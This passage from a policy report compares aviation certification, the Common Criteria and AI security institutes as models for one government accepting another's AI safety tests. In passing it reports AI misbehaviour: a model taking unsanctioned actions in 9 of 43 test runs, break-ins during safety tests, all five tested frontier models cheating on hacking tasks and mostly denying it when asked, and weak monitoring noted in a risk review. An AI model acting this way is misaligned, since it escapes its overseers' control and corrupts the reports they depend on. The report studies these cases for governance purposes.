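Trade disputes can also disrupt recognition. In January 2026 President Trump complained that Canada had refused to certify several American Gulfstream business jets, and threatened to decertify all aircraft made in Canada. The US register had 5,425 of these in service, according to *Trump says US decertifying Bombardier Global Express until Canada certifies Gulfstream* (2026), though it was unclear how he could carry out the threat, since certification is the FAA's job. Canada's regulator approved the remaining jets on 23 February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Greenlights All Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats* (2026). It may have been ready to approve them anyway, but outsiders can no longer easily tell whether the approval reflects an engineering judgement or a trade dispute, which they need to know for recognition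 to be useful.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed certifying jurisdictions for their oversight of AI, adapting ICAO's audits and the FAA's penalties. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify the jurisdictions, and national regulators would continue to deal with the companies.

The IAIO would first set minimum standards. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, every certified jurisdiction would license three things:

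- the development and release of any model whose training takes more than a set amount of compute, for example 10²⁴ operations;
- the firms that train models on a large scale;
- data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 advanced chips.

Developers would have to tell their regulator about a model before building it, and the developers or an outside evaluator would assess its risks. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed firms. Legislators would make developers liable for harm. The compute threshold would have to change as algorithms improve.

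Before certifying a jurisdiction, the IAIO would check that the jurisdiction had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. A country too small to run its own AI regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor firms on its behalf, and would then handle only the legal penalties itself.

Certified states would then ban imports with uncertified AI in their supply chains, and could withhold chips, models and other AI inputs from uncertified jurisdictions. Trager and colleagues argue that WTO law would allow such restrictions under its exceptions for safety and security. They also suggest making the bans a condition of certification. States usually hope that others will make the political effort to enforce an agreement, but under this rule a state would need to make an effort to avoid enforcing it. The drawback is that if one key market left, others might follow, and the regime could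 fall back to voluntary bans or collapse.

A few states could start the organisation and rely on the trade restrictions to draw in the rest, according to *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack's summary of the plan. The ozone treaty's trade sanctions worked similarly.

Other parts of the design come from shipping and banking. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits states, and ports in other countries can detain or turn away ships from states that fall short. Some maritime rules require states to write enforcement into their own law. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded to combat money laundering, assesses whether a country has the right laws and whether its authorities achieve 11 defined outcomes. It puts countries with weak controls on public "black" and "grey" lists.

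Trager and colleagues cite two comparisons as evidence that such regimes work. Civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, the year of the Chicago Convention, and 23 in 2019, despite carrying many thousands of times more passengers. Compliance with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Neither comparison proves much about the institutions. Aircraft became far more reliable over those 75 years for reasons that had little to do with audits, and Trager and colleagues themselves say the effect on money laundering is hard to assess. The FATF figures do suggest that listing non-compliant countries and threatening their access to markets can get many governments to change their laws.

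### How far the analogy holds

An ordinary product certificate would not have covered the break-ins during safety tests in 2026, because they happened inside companies. The IAIO's standards would start to apply before training begins, and the home regulator would enforce them inside the laboratory. On this point, the proposal suits AI better than simply copying aviation's recognition of certificates would.

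The aviation comparison fits less well for tests. Aircraft engineers share methods for working out how a system can fail and how bad each failure would be, and EASA could require Boeing to follow them. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) reports that the aviation community has acknowledged that its certification frameworks break down when applied to AI systems as a whole. The paper argues that aviation's requirements can still apply to the documents that specify how an AI system should behave. For example, each document would have to state the context in which it is valid. Complete documents would help a foreign regulator, but they wouldn't show whether the model behaves as described.

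Aviation regulators also have a very large record of flights and crashes to draw on. The panel that reviewed the MAX put the worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. By a standard rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. It would therefore take about 7.5 million flights without a fatal crash to show that a new design's fatal crash rate is below one in 2.5 million. No design has that record when it enters service, so regulators have to rely on analysis and on experience with earlier aircraft. There is no such earlier experience with AI catastrophes. Comparable laboratories would need a combined 3,000 years of operation without a catastrophe to show in the same way that a laboratory's yearly chance of causing one is below 0.1%.

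No government gains a strategic advantage from an unsafe airliner, and Trager and colleagues concede that this makes aviation easier to govern. They write that the interests of the UN Security Council's five permanent members align in aviation but diverge somewhat in AI, and that some states might use the IAIO to learn what their rivals' leading companies can do. As a partial remedy, they suggest reserving board seats for the most advanced AI states, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. This might persuade those states to join, but it would also give them more say over the standards that bind them.

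Trager and colleagues have a fuller answer on secrets, though they admit it would not completely solve the problem. Because national regulators would inspect the companies, most sensitive details would never reach the IAIO. Where a standard depended on secret knowledge, a state could recommend it without giving the technical reasons, or brief a few trusted officials, much as states share intelligence with the IAEA. But such secrecy can let dangers go unnoticed, as the MAX also shows. EASA missed MCAS because it did not know what to ask about, and an IAIO that saw only a regulator's procedures would know even less about a particular AI model.

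The penalty is also much broader than a grounding. In March 2019 countries grounded one type of aircraft and continued to accept the FAA's other approvals. If the IAIO found that the United States had mishandled one dangerous model, withdrawing certification would block goods made with any American AI, and few governments would want to do that. Trager and colleagues do allow for the IAIO or a leading state to monitor individual firms as a condition of trade, but they warn that this would be controversial and might make IAIO certification less valuable. Monitoring firms still seems necessary, because regulators need a penalty small enough that they would use it.

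Even a well-aimed ban might be hard to enforce. Customs officers can recognise a 737, but they cannot tell from inspecting a pump whether its designer used an uncertified AI model. Certifiers of sustainable timber deal with a similar problem by tracking wood through every owner. Trager and colleagues think digital equivalents are possible, though they accept that software is harder to control than physical goods.

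The proposal covers only civilian AI, leaving out systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. Trager and colleagues start with civilian AI because private companies lead the field, governments were already discussing civilian rules, and arms control is slow and often fails. They add that civilian standards would influence military systems indirectly, since armed forces build on civilian technology, and that inspectors would gain experience that a later military agreement could use. These are good reasons for not waiting, but the exclusion matters more for AI than for aviation. A government could remove a frontier project from the IAIO's reach by taking it under direct authority, and would be most likely to do so with the projects of greatest strategic value.

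Later writers have mostly drawn on particular features of aviation governance. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) praises ICAO and the IMO for combining common standards, audits and accident investigation, but concludes that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models". *Beyond Training* (2026) finds aviation most useful as a guide to incident reporting. It cites a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to separate the reporting of AI incidents from legal liability and have independent authorities investigate them. It also observes that aviation accepts some failures and invests heavily in learning from each one. Nobody could accept a catastrophe as a way to learn, but people could learn many of the same lessons from smaller incidents.

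Independent investigation would be a large change from current practice in AI. Anthropic, for example, investigated its own break-ins. After the Lion Air crash, by contrast, Indonesia published a preliminary report within a month, after investigators from Australia, Singapore and the United States helped read the flight recorder.

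## Common Criteria: recognising foreign security tests

Governments have accepted one another's computer security tests for more than 25 years, even though an intelligence agency may well gain from a hidden flaw in an ally's computers, a conflict of interest that no government has over the safety of an ally's airliners. Governments test products such as firewalls, smart cards and payment terminals against the Common Criteria, an international standard for checking whether a product's security features work as its maker claims. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), member governments plan to accept the certificates that other members issue.

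Thirteen countries took part in the May 2000 version of CCRA's *Arrangement on the Recognition of Common Criteria Certificates*. Its signatories include America's National Security Agency (NSA) and Australia's Defence Signals Directorate, which intercept foreign communications as well as protecting their own governments' systems. Their cooperation is a closer precedent for frontier AI than aviation is, because they help each other with security while keeping secrets from each other.

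### From protection profile to foreign buyer

Suppose a Spanish company wanted to sell a new firewall abroad in 2018. It would probably start from a protection profile, a document that sets security requirements for a category of products. The company would write a more specific document about what its own firewall protects against, then hire a laboratory licensed by the Spanish certification scheme. The laboratory, usually a commercial business, would study the design, run tests and try to break in.

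The laboratory reports to the national certification body, which supervises the evaluation, reviews the findings and issues the certificate. In Spain this was the National Cryptologic Centre, part of the intelligence service. The certificate database sec-certs has an example from March 2018, when Applus Laboratories passed a product made by Panda Security, a Bilbao company, at a fairly low level. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security tells buyers in *Common Criteria* that a certificate is neither an endorsement nor a warranty.

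A foreign government can read the certificate and a public report, but it doesn't normally see the laboratory's detailed findings. Germany's BSI was in much the same position with the British tests of Mythos. But the BSI would know a good deal about how the Spanish certifiers of the firewall worked, because Common Criteria members check each other's schemes.

The main check on certification bodies is "shadow certification". The European agreement, SOG-IS's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010), requires experts from at least two other members to follow a new body's work on two products. The existing members must then agree unanimously to accept its certificates. They also aim to reassess each body at least every five years, although these assessments are voluntary under both the European agreement and the CCRA.

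The CCRA is not legally binding. Its members have said they will not try to enforce it in any court, and if two of them cannot settle a disagreement, one may stop recognising the affected certificates.

### Who belongs, and who does the testing

Twenty-six governments signed the current version of the arrangement in September 2014, and Cyprus became the 36th member in August 2025, according to CCRA's *News and Events*. Other recent members include Ukraine, Bangladesh, Jordan and Belgium. The total may have grown since, because the annual Common Criteria conference scheduled another signing for 29 September 2026 (ICCC, *Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) New Member Signing Ceremony*).

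Neither China nor Russia was among the 36 members. China has adopted the Common Criteria as a national standard, which harmonises its rules with the members', but they do not recognise its security tests. To join, China would need the consent of every existing member, including the United States.

Many members don't test anything. In March 2023, 18 of them ran schemes that issued certificates, and the others only accepted certificates from abroad. Marwala hopes to bring this advantage to AI, so that a country without its own expert testers can still use the results. But testing takes money and staff, and countries can stop doing it without losing access to other countries' results. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019, though it still accepts them from others. Its National Cyber Security Centre said that there was little demand and that evaluating individual products was becoming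 less relevant to security as a whole. Singapore left the arrangement in 2015 because it could not staff its programme adequately, rejoined the next year, and became an issuer in 2019.

### Seven levels and a falling ceiling

The Common Criteria has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, which describe how thoroughly a laboratory examines a product. At EAL2, the laboratory works mainly from descriptions of the product's interfaces and basic design. Mandatory source code review starts at EAL4, and EAL7 requires formal mathematical verification of the design. A separate scale, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, describes how capable an attacker the product must withstand. A product with a high EAL has been examined closely but may still be insecure.

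Governments in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) recognise each other's certificates only up to a maximum assurance level, which they have lowered twice. SOG-IS, a smaller group of European countries, has kept a higher limit.

| Agreement | General ceiling | Special terms |
|---|---|---|
| SOG-IS, 1999 | EAL7 | Only for certificates from Germany, France, Britain and, from 2009, the Netherlands |
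| CCRA, 2000 | EAL4 | None |
| SOG-IS, 2010 | EAL4 | Up to EAL7 in agreed technical domains |
| CCRA, 2014 | EAL2 | Up to EAL4 for products that follow a collaborative protection profile |

The European history comes from BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates*. A technical domain is a group of similar products for which the members have worked out shared attack methods. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, lists two: smart cards and similar devices, and hardware protected by a security box, such as payment terminals. A collaborative protection profile is one that governments, manufacturers and laboratories have written together and the CCRA's management committee has endorsed.

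If the Spanish firewall had an EAL2 certificate, both Germany and the United States would accept it. If the company had paid for EAL4 instead, Germany would accept the whole evaluation under the European agreement. The United States would not be committed to accepting the extra checks, including the source code review, unless the firewall followed a collaborative profile.

### Cryptography and government secrets

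Under the Common Criteria, evaluators check whether a product uses encryption as its maker claims. The standard has traditionally given no method for judging whether an encryption algorithm is mathematically strong, so national schemes have to arrange any such assessment themselves.

In February 2025 the CCRA published a common specification for writing cryptographic requirements. That November, a group updating the disk encryption profiles added material to align them with CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms for American national security systems. Manufacturers can work from the specification's common wording, but each government still decides which encryption it trusts to protect its own secrets.

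The national security exception is in Article 3 of the 2000 arrangement, and the European agreement of 2010 repeats it almost word for word. If a government is considering a product to protect classified information, it may refuse to recognise the certificate "in respect of that application only". This is much narrower than the GATT's security exception, because the government must still accept the certificate for everything else. The arrangement also lets members make separate agreements about sensitive government systems.

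A German tax office could therefore install the firewall in 2018 on the basis of its Spanish certificate. If the foreign ministry wanted to use it to protect classified cables, the BSI could disregard the certificate for that use and have German evaluators study the source code and encryption. The tax office could still keep its firewalls. The company would probably cooperate, since it wants the contract and the BSI can refuse to approve the product. The BSI had no comparable leverage over Anthropic in April 2026.

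### Did governments stop trusting each other?

Under these rules, recognition seems to shrink as the security stakes rise. Governments accept the simplest tests from every CCRA member that issues certificates and more demanding ones from a few neighbours, and they can refuse all foreign tests for state secrets. But the ceilings may instead be lower because deep evaluations were slow, expensive and hard to compare.

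Gerald Krummeck, who ran a German testing laboratory, favoured the first explanation. In atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), he wrote that some nations had apparently decided they could no longer trust others' certificates at the levels they used to accept. He blamed the CCRA's management committee for failing to set a high enough common standard. Krummeck was inferring the governments' motives, and his laboratory had a commercial interest in thorough evaluations. A reader replied that the real reasons were time, effort and cost, since some evaluations took so long that the manufacturer had stopped selling the product by the time the evaluation finished.

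When the CCRA's members announced the 2014 revision, they said they wanted to improve the security of certified products without raising costs or delaying sales, and to get "reasonable, comparable, reproducible and cost-effective" results. When the management committee set out the plan in 2012, two unnamed nations objected to lowering the ceiling on recognition to EAL2 for products without a collaborative profile (CCRA, 2012).

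The two explanations overlap, because a government has good reason to distrust certificates if laboratories in different countries apply the same level differently. In another post, atsec (2013) complained that the CCRA had never specified how competent schemes and laboratories needed to be, or overseen them well enough to make their results comparable. It also pointed out that, a year after the committee announced its plan, none of the 119 protection profiles on the CCRA's website was collaborative. The first collaborative profile appeared in February 2015.

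Europe's experience suggests that doubts about competence mattered more than the stakes. A forged passport can get a criminal or a spy across a border. Yet the laws on identity documents require the software in their chips to have at least EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5, the hardest attack test, under the SOG-IS agreement, according to *The new paradigm of security certification* (2020) by Eurosmart, a digital security industry group. If recognition simply shrank as stakes rose, passports should be among the first products every country insisted on testing for itself.

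European governments accept these certificates because they have agreed on how to attack a smart card and have checked who can do it well. A certification body that wants recognition above EAL4 must have held ordinary status for more than a year and issued at least three recognised certificates. It then goes through shadow certification again in the relevant technical domain, and the other members can ask it to analyse products they choose and inspect its laboratories. Spain's body had recognition up to EAL4 when the agreement began in 2010, but the BSI accepted its high-level smart card certificates only from May 2013.

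Certificates from mid-2026 show the same division between products. Sec-certs' *Common Criteria* lists an American certificate for Juniper's network software at EAL1, and French certificates for identity chips, issued within days of it, at EAL4 and EAL5 with additions. EAL1 may understate how thoroughly the Juniper software was tested, because a detailed protection profile can require checks that EAL1 does not.

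A government can still refuse a foreign certificate for products that handle classified information, regardless of the certificate's level or the laboratory's skill. This is probably because a competent foreign certifier might have a reason to leave a flaw unreported. Shared testing methods cannot remove that suspicion, especially when the certifier belongs to an intelligence service.

AI testers face both problems. They could reduce the first by agreeing on ways to test a model's hacking ability and watching each other run the tests, as smart card evaluators did. That took years even for small, fairly standard devices, and AI models change much faster. It also would not solve the second problem, which is that governments may withhold information about a dangerous model for security reasons.

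### What the EU changed

The EU has since replaced its members' separate schemes with a common one, the EUCC, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). Manufacturers have been able to use it since 27 February 2025, and certification remains voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Cybersecurity certification framework*. The old national schemes have been unable to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026, according to atsec's *One year of EUCC*. A Spanish firewall maker applying for certification now would get an EU certificate that every member state has to recognise.

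The scheme's "substantial" level covers AVA_VAN.1 and 2, and its "high" level covers 3 to 5. Laboratories can normally test at AVA_VAN.4 or 5 only if a technical domain or an approved protection profile supplies a shared method. Bodies that issue "high" certificates must now undergo peer assessment, which used to be voluntary, at least every five years. If a body fails to correct its problems in time, a committee of national authorities can publish a negative opinion on it. Member states keep their powers over national security, so a government can still apply its own tests to equipment that handles its secrets.

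The EU also lets private companies issue certificates. The 2010 SOG-IS agreement excluded purely commercial certification bodies because it relied on trust between government organisations. Atsec, a testing company, now has a certification body that can issue "high" certificates up to AVA_VAN.4 and plans to work with atsec's own laboratories in Sweden and Germany. The regulation requires testers and certifiers to operate independently, but their close ties resemble those between Boeing and the staff who approved its designs on the FAA's behalf. Peer assessors will have to judge whether atsec's certifiers and testers are independent in practice.

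The Common Criteria rule on product changes would also be difficult to apply to AI. A company must promise that the products it sells under a certificate are "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory tested, and a major change requires a new evaluation. Developers often update AI models and the filters around them, so they would need either frequent retesting or an agreement with regulators on which changes are minor.

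Recognition has become less certain for countries outside the EU. They now need a mutual recognition agreement with the EU and an independent public authority that can investigate and impose penalties. For "high" certificates, they must also accept a joint mechanism equivalent to the EU's peer assessments. A 2023 draft said that member states should end their participation in the CCRA in the areas the new scheme covers, which Eurosmart (2023) marked as a critical issue. The European Commission's final text lets member states continue existing arrangements with outside countries "for a limited period", without saying how long. Eurosmart (2024) still called international recognition a significant uncertainty and urged member states to uphold the CCRA until the EU had an equivalent. In practice, the two systems remain connected for now. In 2026 the CCRA's website was hosting French certificates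 issued under the EU scheme, according to records in sec-certs.

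## AI security institutes: joint tests and secret findings

A handful of public institutes test frontier models and compare findings, but no group of governments has promised to accept each other's verdicts on these models, as the Common Criteria countries do for firewalls. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the government's science and technology department, according to its website. Leading companies have let it test their models before release, and Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the US standards agency, NIST.

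Both countries helped found the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members try to agree on how to measure a model, but each government still decides for itself whether the model is safe enough.

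### How much the method changes the score

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported that in its first joint exercise, members ran a model on two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and documented their methods so that they could discuss how differences in method affected the results. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reports that Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise in February 2025, which looked at how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

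The third exercise was larger and gives the best evidence of how far a score depends on the tester. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, Britain and the European Commission. The United States did not take part, although the testers used CAISI's version of one set of hacking tasks.

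Britain led the hacking half of the exercise. British, Australian and EU testers gave capture-the-flag tasks to two models, which they called Model E and Model F. Developers had released both openly, so all three teams could test the same models. One set of tasks, Cybench, had 40 professional-level problems, and the other, Intercode, had 79 that proved much easier. Each model normally got ten attempts at a task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The testers then changed one setting at a time.

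| What the testers changed | What happened to the scores |
|---|---|
| Harder tasks (Cybench instead of Intercode) | Model E fell from 67.5% to 10.5%, Model F from 56.5% to 8.2% |
| Temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39%; Model F changed little |
| Instructions to reason in a particular way | Model E's Intercode score fell from 67.5% to about 62%, Model F's from 56.5% to between 51% and 56%; no significant effect overall |
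| Twice as many tokens | Almost no extra successes |
| One tool removed | A slight fall, because the models usually found a way around |

Many of the settings made less difference than the testers had expected. Temperature was the exception, but it affected only Model E, probably because Model F's other settings already stopped it from choosing very improbable words and Model E's did not. A second laboratory could therefore use the published temperature and still get a different score if its other settings differed. Seah and colleagues attribute the decline to Model E in their analysis but to Model F in their closing recommendations, so an official who read only the recommendations would worry about the wrong model.

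How testers count successes may matter more than any of these settings. Model E solved 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model F did so on 45. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt. If Britain reports the average over all attempts, the score is 30%. If Germany counts the task as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds, the model has a 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, chance of getting credit for it. Both methods are accurate, but the second is probably more relevant when an attacker is patient.

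Faults in the tests caused some of the failures. In one task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was actually "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed Intercode attempts and 40% of Model F's. More capable models might have worked around these faults, but the scores may still be too low, and underestimating a model's dangerous abilities is worse than overestimating them.

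Singapore led the other half, which tested whether two different models would commit fraud or leak private information when acting as agents, using tools to carry out tasks. Each model faced 156 tasks in each of nine languages. One behaved safely about 46% of the time on average and the other about 23%. People and two AI graders checked the results, and the AI graders disagreed with the people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language. The AI graders were usually more lenient.

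Even the human-checked scores need interpretation. On tasks involving private information, one model seemed 8 percentage points safer in Farsi than in English. The Canadian testers concluded that it was probably just worse at carrying out harmful instructions in Farsi and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. The Canadian and French chapters also give different English scores for the other model, 57.1% and 60%.

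The institutes have kept working on these problems. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) jointly tested whether agents leak data during ordinary use, partly because human and automated graders had disagreed about such cases. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science then issued guidance on automated testing, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026). European smart card evaluators began in much the same way, by agreeing on methods, before their governments raised the highest level of certificate they would recognise.

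### What Germany would need from a British result

Germany's BSI would need shared methods, the raw results, and confirmation that the British had tested the version of a model it was worried about, with enough access to find problems. Someone would also need the authority to act on the results.

The version tested matters because testers often switch off the filters that customers get. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI tested Mythos 5 without these filters in the run-up to the August 2026 incident. Results from such tests are useful for judging what thieves could do with stolen weights, but much less informative about what a paying customer could do.

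Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, assuming the runs were independent. The BSI would need the number of runs as well as the percentage to calculate that range.

AISI has also changed its methods since the incident, when giving models internet access was standard in its hacking tests. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), UK AISI explains that it paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet controls, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs them, and that by 1 October it could resume most of its work. These changes were sensible, but a model's July and November results may no longer be comparable, even though both came from AISI.

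Raw results matter because models cheat on tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks in 2026, and all five cheated, mostly without admitting it when asked. A score cannot show whether a model broke into the target or fooled the scoring. To find out, the BSI would need transcripts of what the model did. Institutes divided the analysis of transcripts among themselves in the third joint exercise, but those transcripts came from openly released models. The transcripts from the Mythos 5 incident went to Anthropic, which needed to study them. A foreign government would need the same access to check AISI's reading of them.

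An institute can lose access to new models. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked that new models be kept from AISI, Stan reports. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI and offered it only to a set of American organisations. US officials wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. That is understandable if a model can find flaws faster than people can fix them, but British hospitals and banks run much of the same software. The request lasted only a few weeks, and in October the administration's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times.

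Because AISI lacks legal powers, it also has little authority to delegate to anyone else. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) proposed that Britain rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it could, but keep the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency. That power would have covered companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on Britain. A similar arrangement let Europe accept American aircraft approvals and then ground the 737 MAX. Without such a power, a regulator that stops trusting a foreign assessment can do little beyond objecting to it.

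The institutes share methods fairly freely, and they share models and transcripts when the developer has already released the model publicly. For the most capable closed models, the developer and its home government decide what to disclose.

### What readers of a public report can miss

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that assesses risks from frontier models, reviewed the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the overall risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that kind of harm. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders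 would suppose. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

A government with only the public version might have reached the same verdict, but it would have put too much weight on the monitoring, which would still be weak when a more capable model arrived. The review is limited because METR relied on Anthropic's account and did not test the models. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

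METR went much further in November, when it used extensive internal data to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had publicly reported that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

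The public sentence was defensible, but it did not show how close the estimate was to Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. Governments deciding whether to prepare for faster progress would want to know about that possibility.

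According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders still couldn't check METR's reasoning. Anthropic said its aim was to keep out information that could speed up other developers. Such information is an ordinary trade secret, but there is also a safety argument for withholding it, because publishing methods for faster AI research would help less careful laboratories too.

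Governments have their own reasons for secrecy. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that America's National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the US government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, of 5 December, said they had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause.

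Days earlier, Anthropic had published separate results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. A panel of outside cryptographers examined them and found that the results did not break the new US standards. Only a small group can examine the restricted findings in this way, so a German bank deciding how fast to replace its encryption has little to go on besides officials' advice to hurry. But publishing the details before people have replaced the vulnerable systems could be worse, because attackers would read them too.

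Tests for weapons capabilities raise a similar problem. A convincing report that a model can help someone make a pathogen might include the questions testers asked, the answers they got and an expert's corrections. These details would give a foreign regulator strong evidence, but they could also help a terrorist make the pathogen. The Paris Declaration's promise to publish non-sensitive findings does not cover this material.

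### Sharing what governments cannot publish

One remedy is to let a few trusted foreigners see the evidence. A BSI specialist with British security clearance could work at AISI, watch the tests and read the transcripts, then tell the German government whether the conclusion is sound. The Common Criteria countries do something similar when they send experts to shadow a new certification body. The specialist could not take the transcripts home, so the BSI would have to trust the judgement of one or two people, though they would be its own staff. Among allies, this seems the most promising option because it addresses doubts about both the testers' competence and their candour.

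It also depends on the developer and the US government. AISI could hardly show a German visitor transcripts that Anthropic had supplied in confidence, or an American model that the US government had asked it not to receive.

Intelligence channels already carry secrets between some of these governments. The cryptography case suggests that these channels can work, since Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that there were unpublished discoveries affecting encryption now in use. They suit urgent warnings better than routine test results. A country that receives intelligence normally needs the originator's permission to pass it on, so Britain might know something important and be unable to tell Germany. Many members of the testing network, such as Kenya, are outside the closest intelligence partnerships. The September request delayed access even for Britain, about as close an intelligence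 partner as the United States has.

Summaries in a common format would reach more countries. METR already uses a short version in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report states near the top that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can learn from that sentence how much the redactions matter without seeing what was redacted. AISI and its partners could add the details that changed scores in the joint exercise, such as the exact model version, which safeguards were on, the number of attempts, the temperature and how testers counted a success.

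A format like this requires few resources, and allies could adopt it soon. But it is useful only if readers trust whoever filled it in, and some secrets are hard to describe even vaguely. METR found in November that certain redactions were hard to describe clearly without giving away what Anthropic had removed.

### Assessors inside the companies

The newest remedy is to have outside evaluators work within the developer. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and workspace, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.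 Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called such access the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compared the assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to step aside.

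The November assessment answers part of this. METR was independent enough to contradict the impression that Anthropic's public report gave, on a subject where the company had a clear interest in the answer. But Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's legal authority. It can only publish its disagreement and hope that someone with power acts on it.

Greater access also did not produce more public evidence. The older terms allowed Anthropic to suppress METR's October review, but it cut nothing. In November, when METR had far more internal data, Anthropic cut most of the best evidence. This is probably because assessors who see more confidential information have more to leave out. Outsiders get a better-informed opinion and a statement of how much of it rests on evidence they cannot see.

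That may be enough for the BSI when it mainly needs an honest and competent opinion. If it needs to check the evidence, it would do better to put one of its own cleared specialists on such a team. The companies could agree to that for an allied country, at least if Washington did not object.

All of these arrangements fail between rivals, because each requires one side to give someone it trusts access to secret information and the other side to believe what that person reports. The United States would not give a Chinese official clearance to read its hacking test results, and an American developer would have good reason to treat a Chinese state assessor with employee-like access as a spy. Beijing has little reason to believe an American nonprofit when an American company has edited the nonprofit's evidence. A common summary form doesn't help either, since a state that wants its rival to underestimate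 its models can fill in the form dishonestly, and the rival has no transcripts to check it against.

Rivals can still check findings about models that anyone can download. UK AISI tested two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If it had AISI's tasks and settings, a Chinese laboratory could repeat the tests on exact copies of the models without having to trust AISI. But rivals can do this only after a developer has released the weights, when it is too late to keep a dangerous model from spreading.

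## The EU AI Act: market access as leverage over foreign developers

The EU's 2024 AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model and fine a company that breaks the Act's rules, whereas Britain's testers depend on developers' goodwill. The Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, even if the company has no office in the EU. American companies make most frontier models, so the Commission's influence over them depends largely on how much they want European customers.

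### What the Act requires

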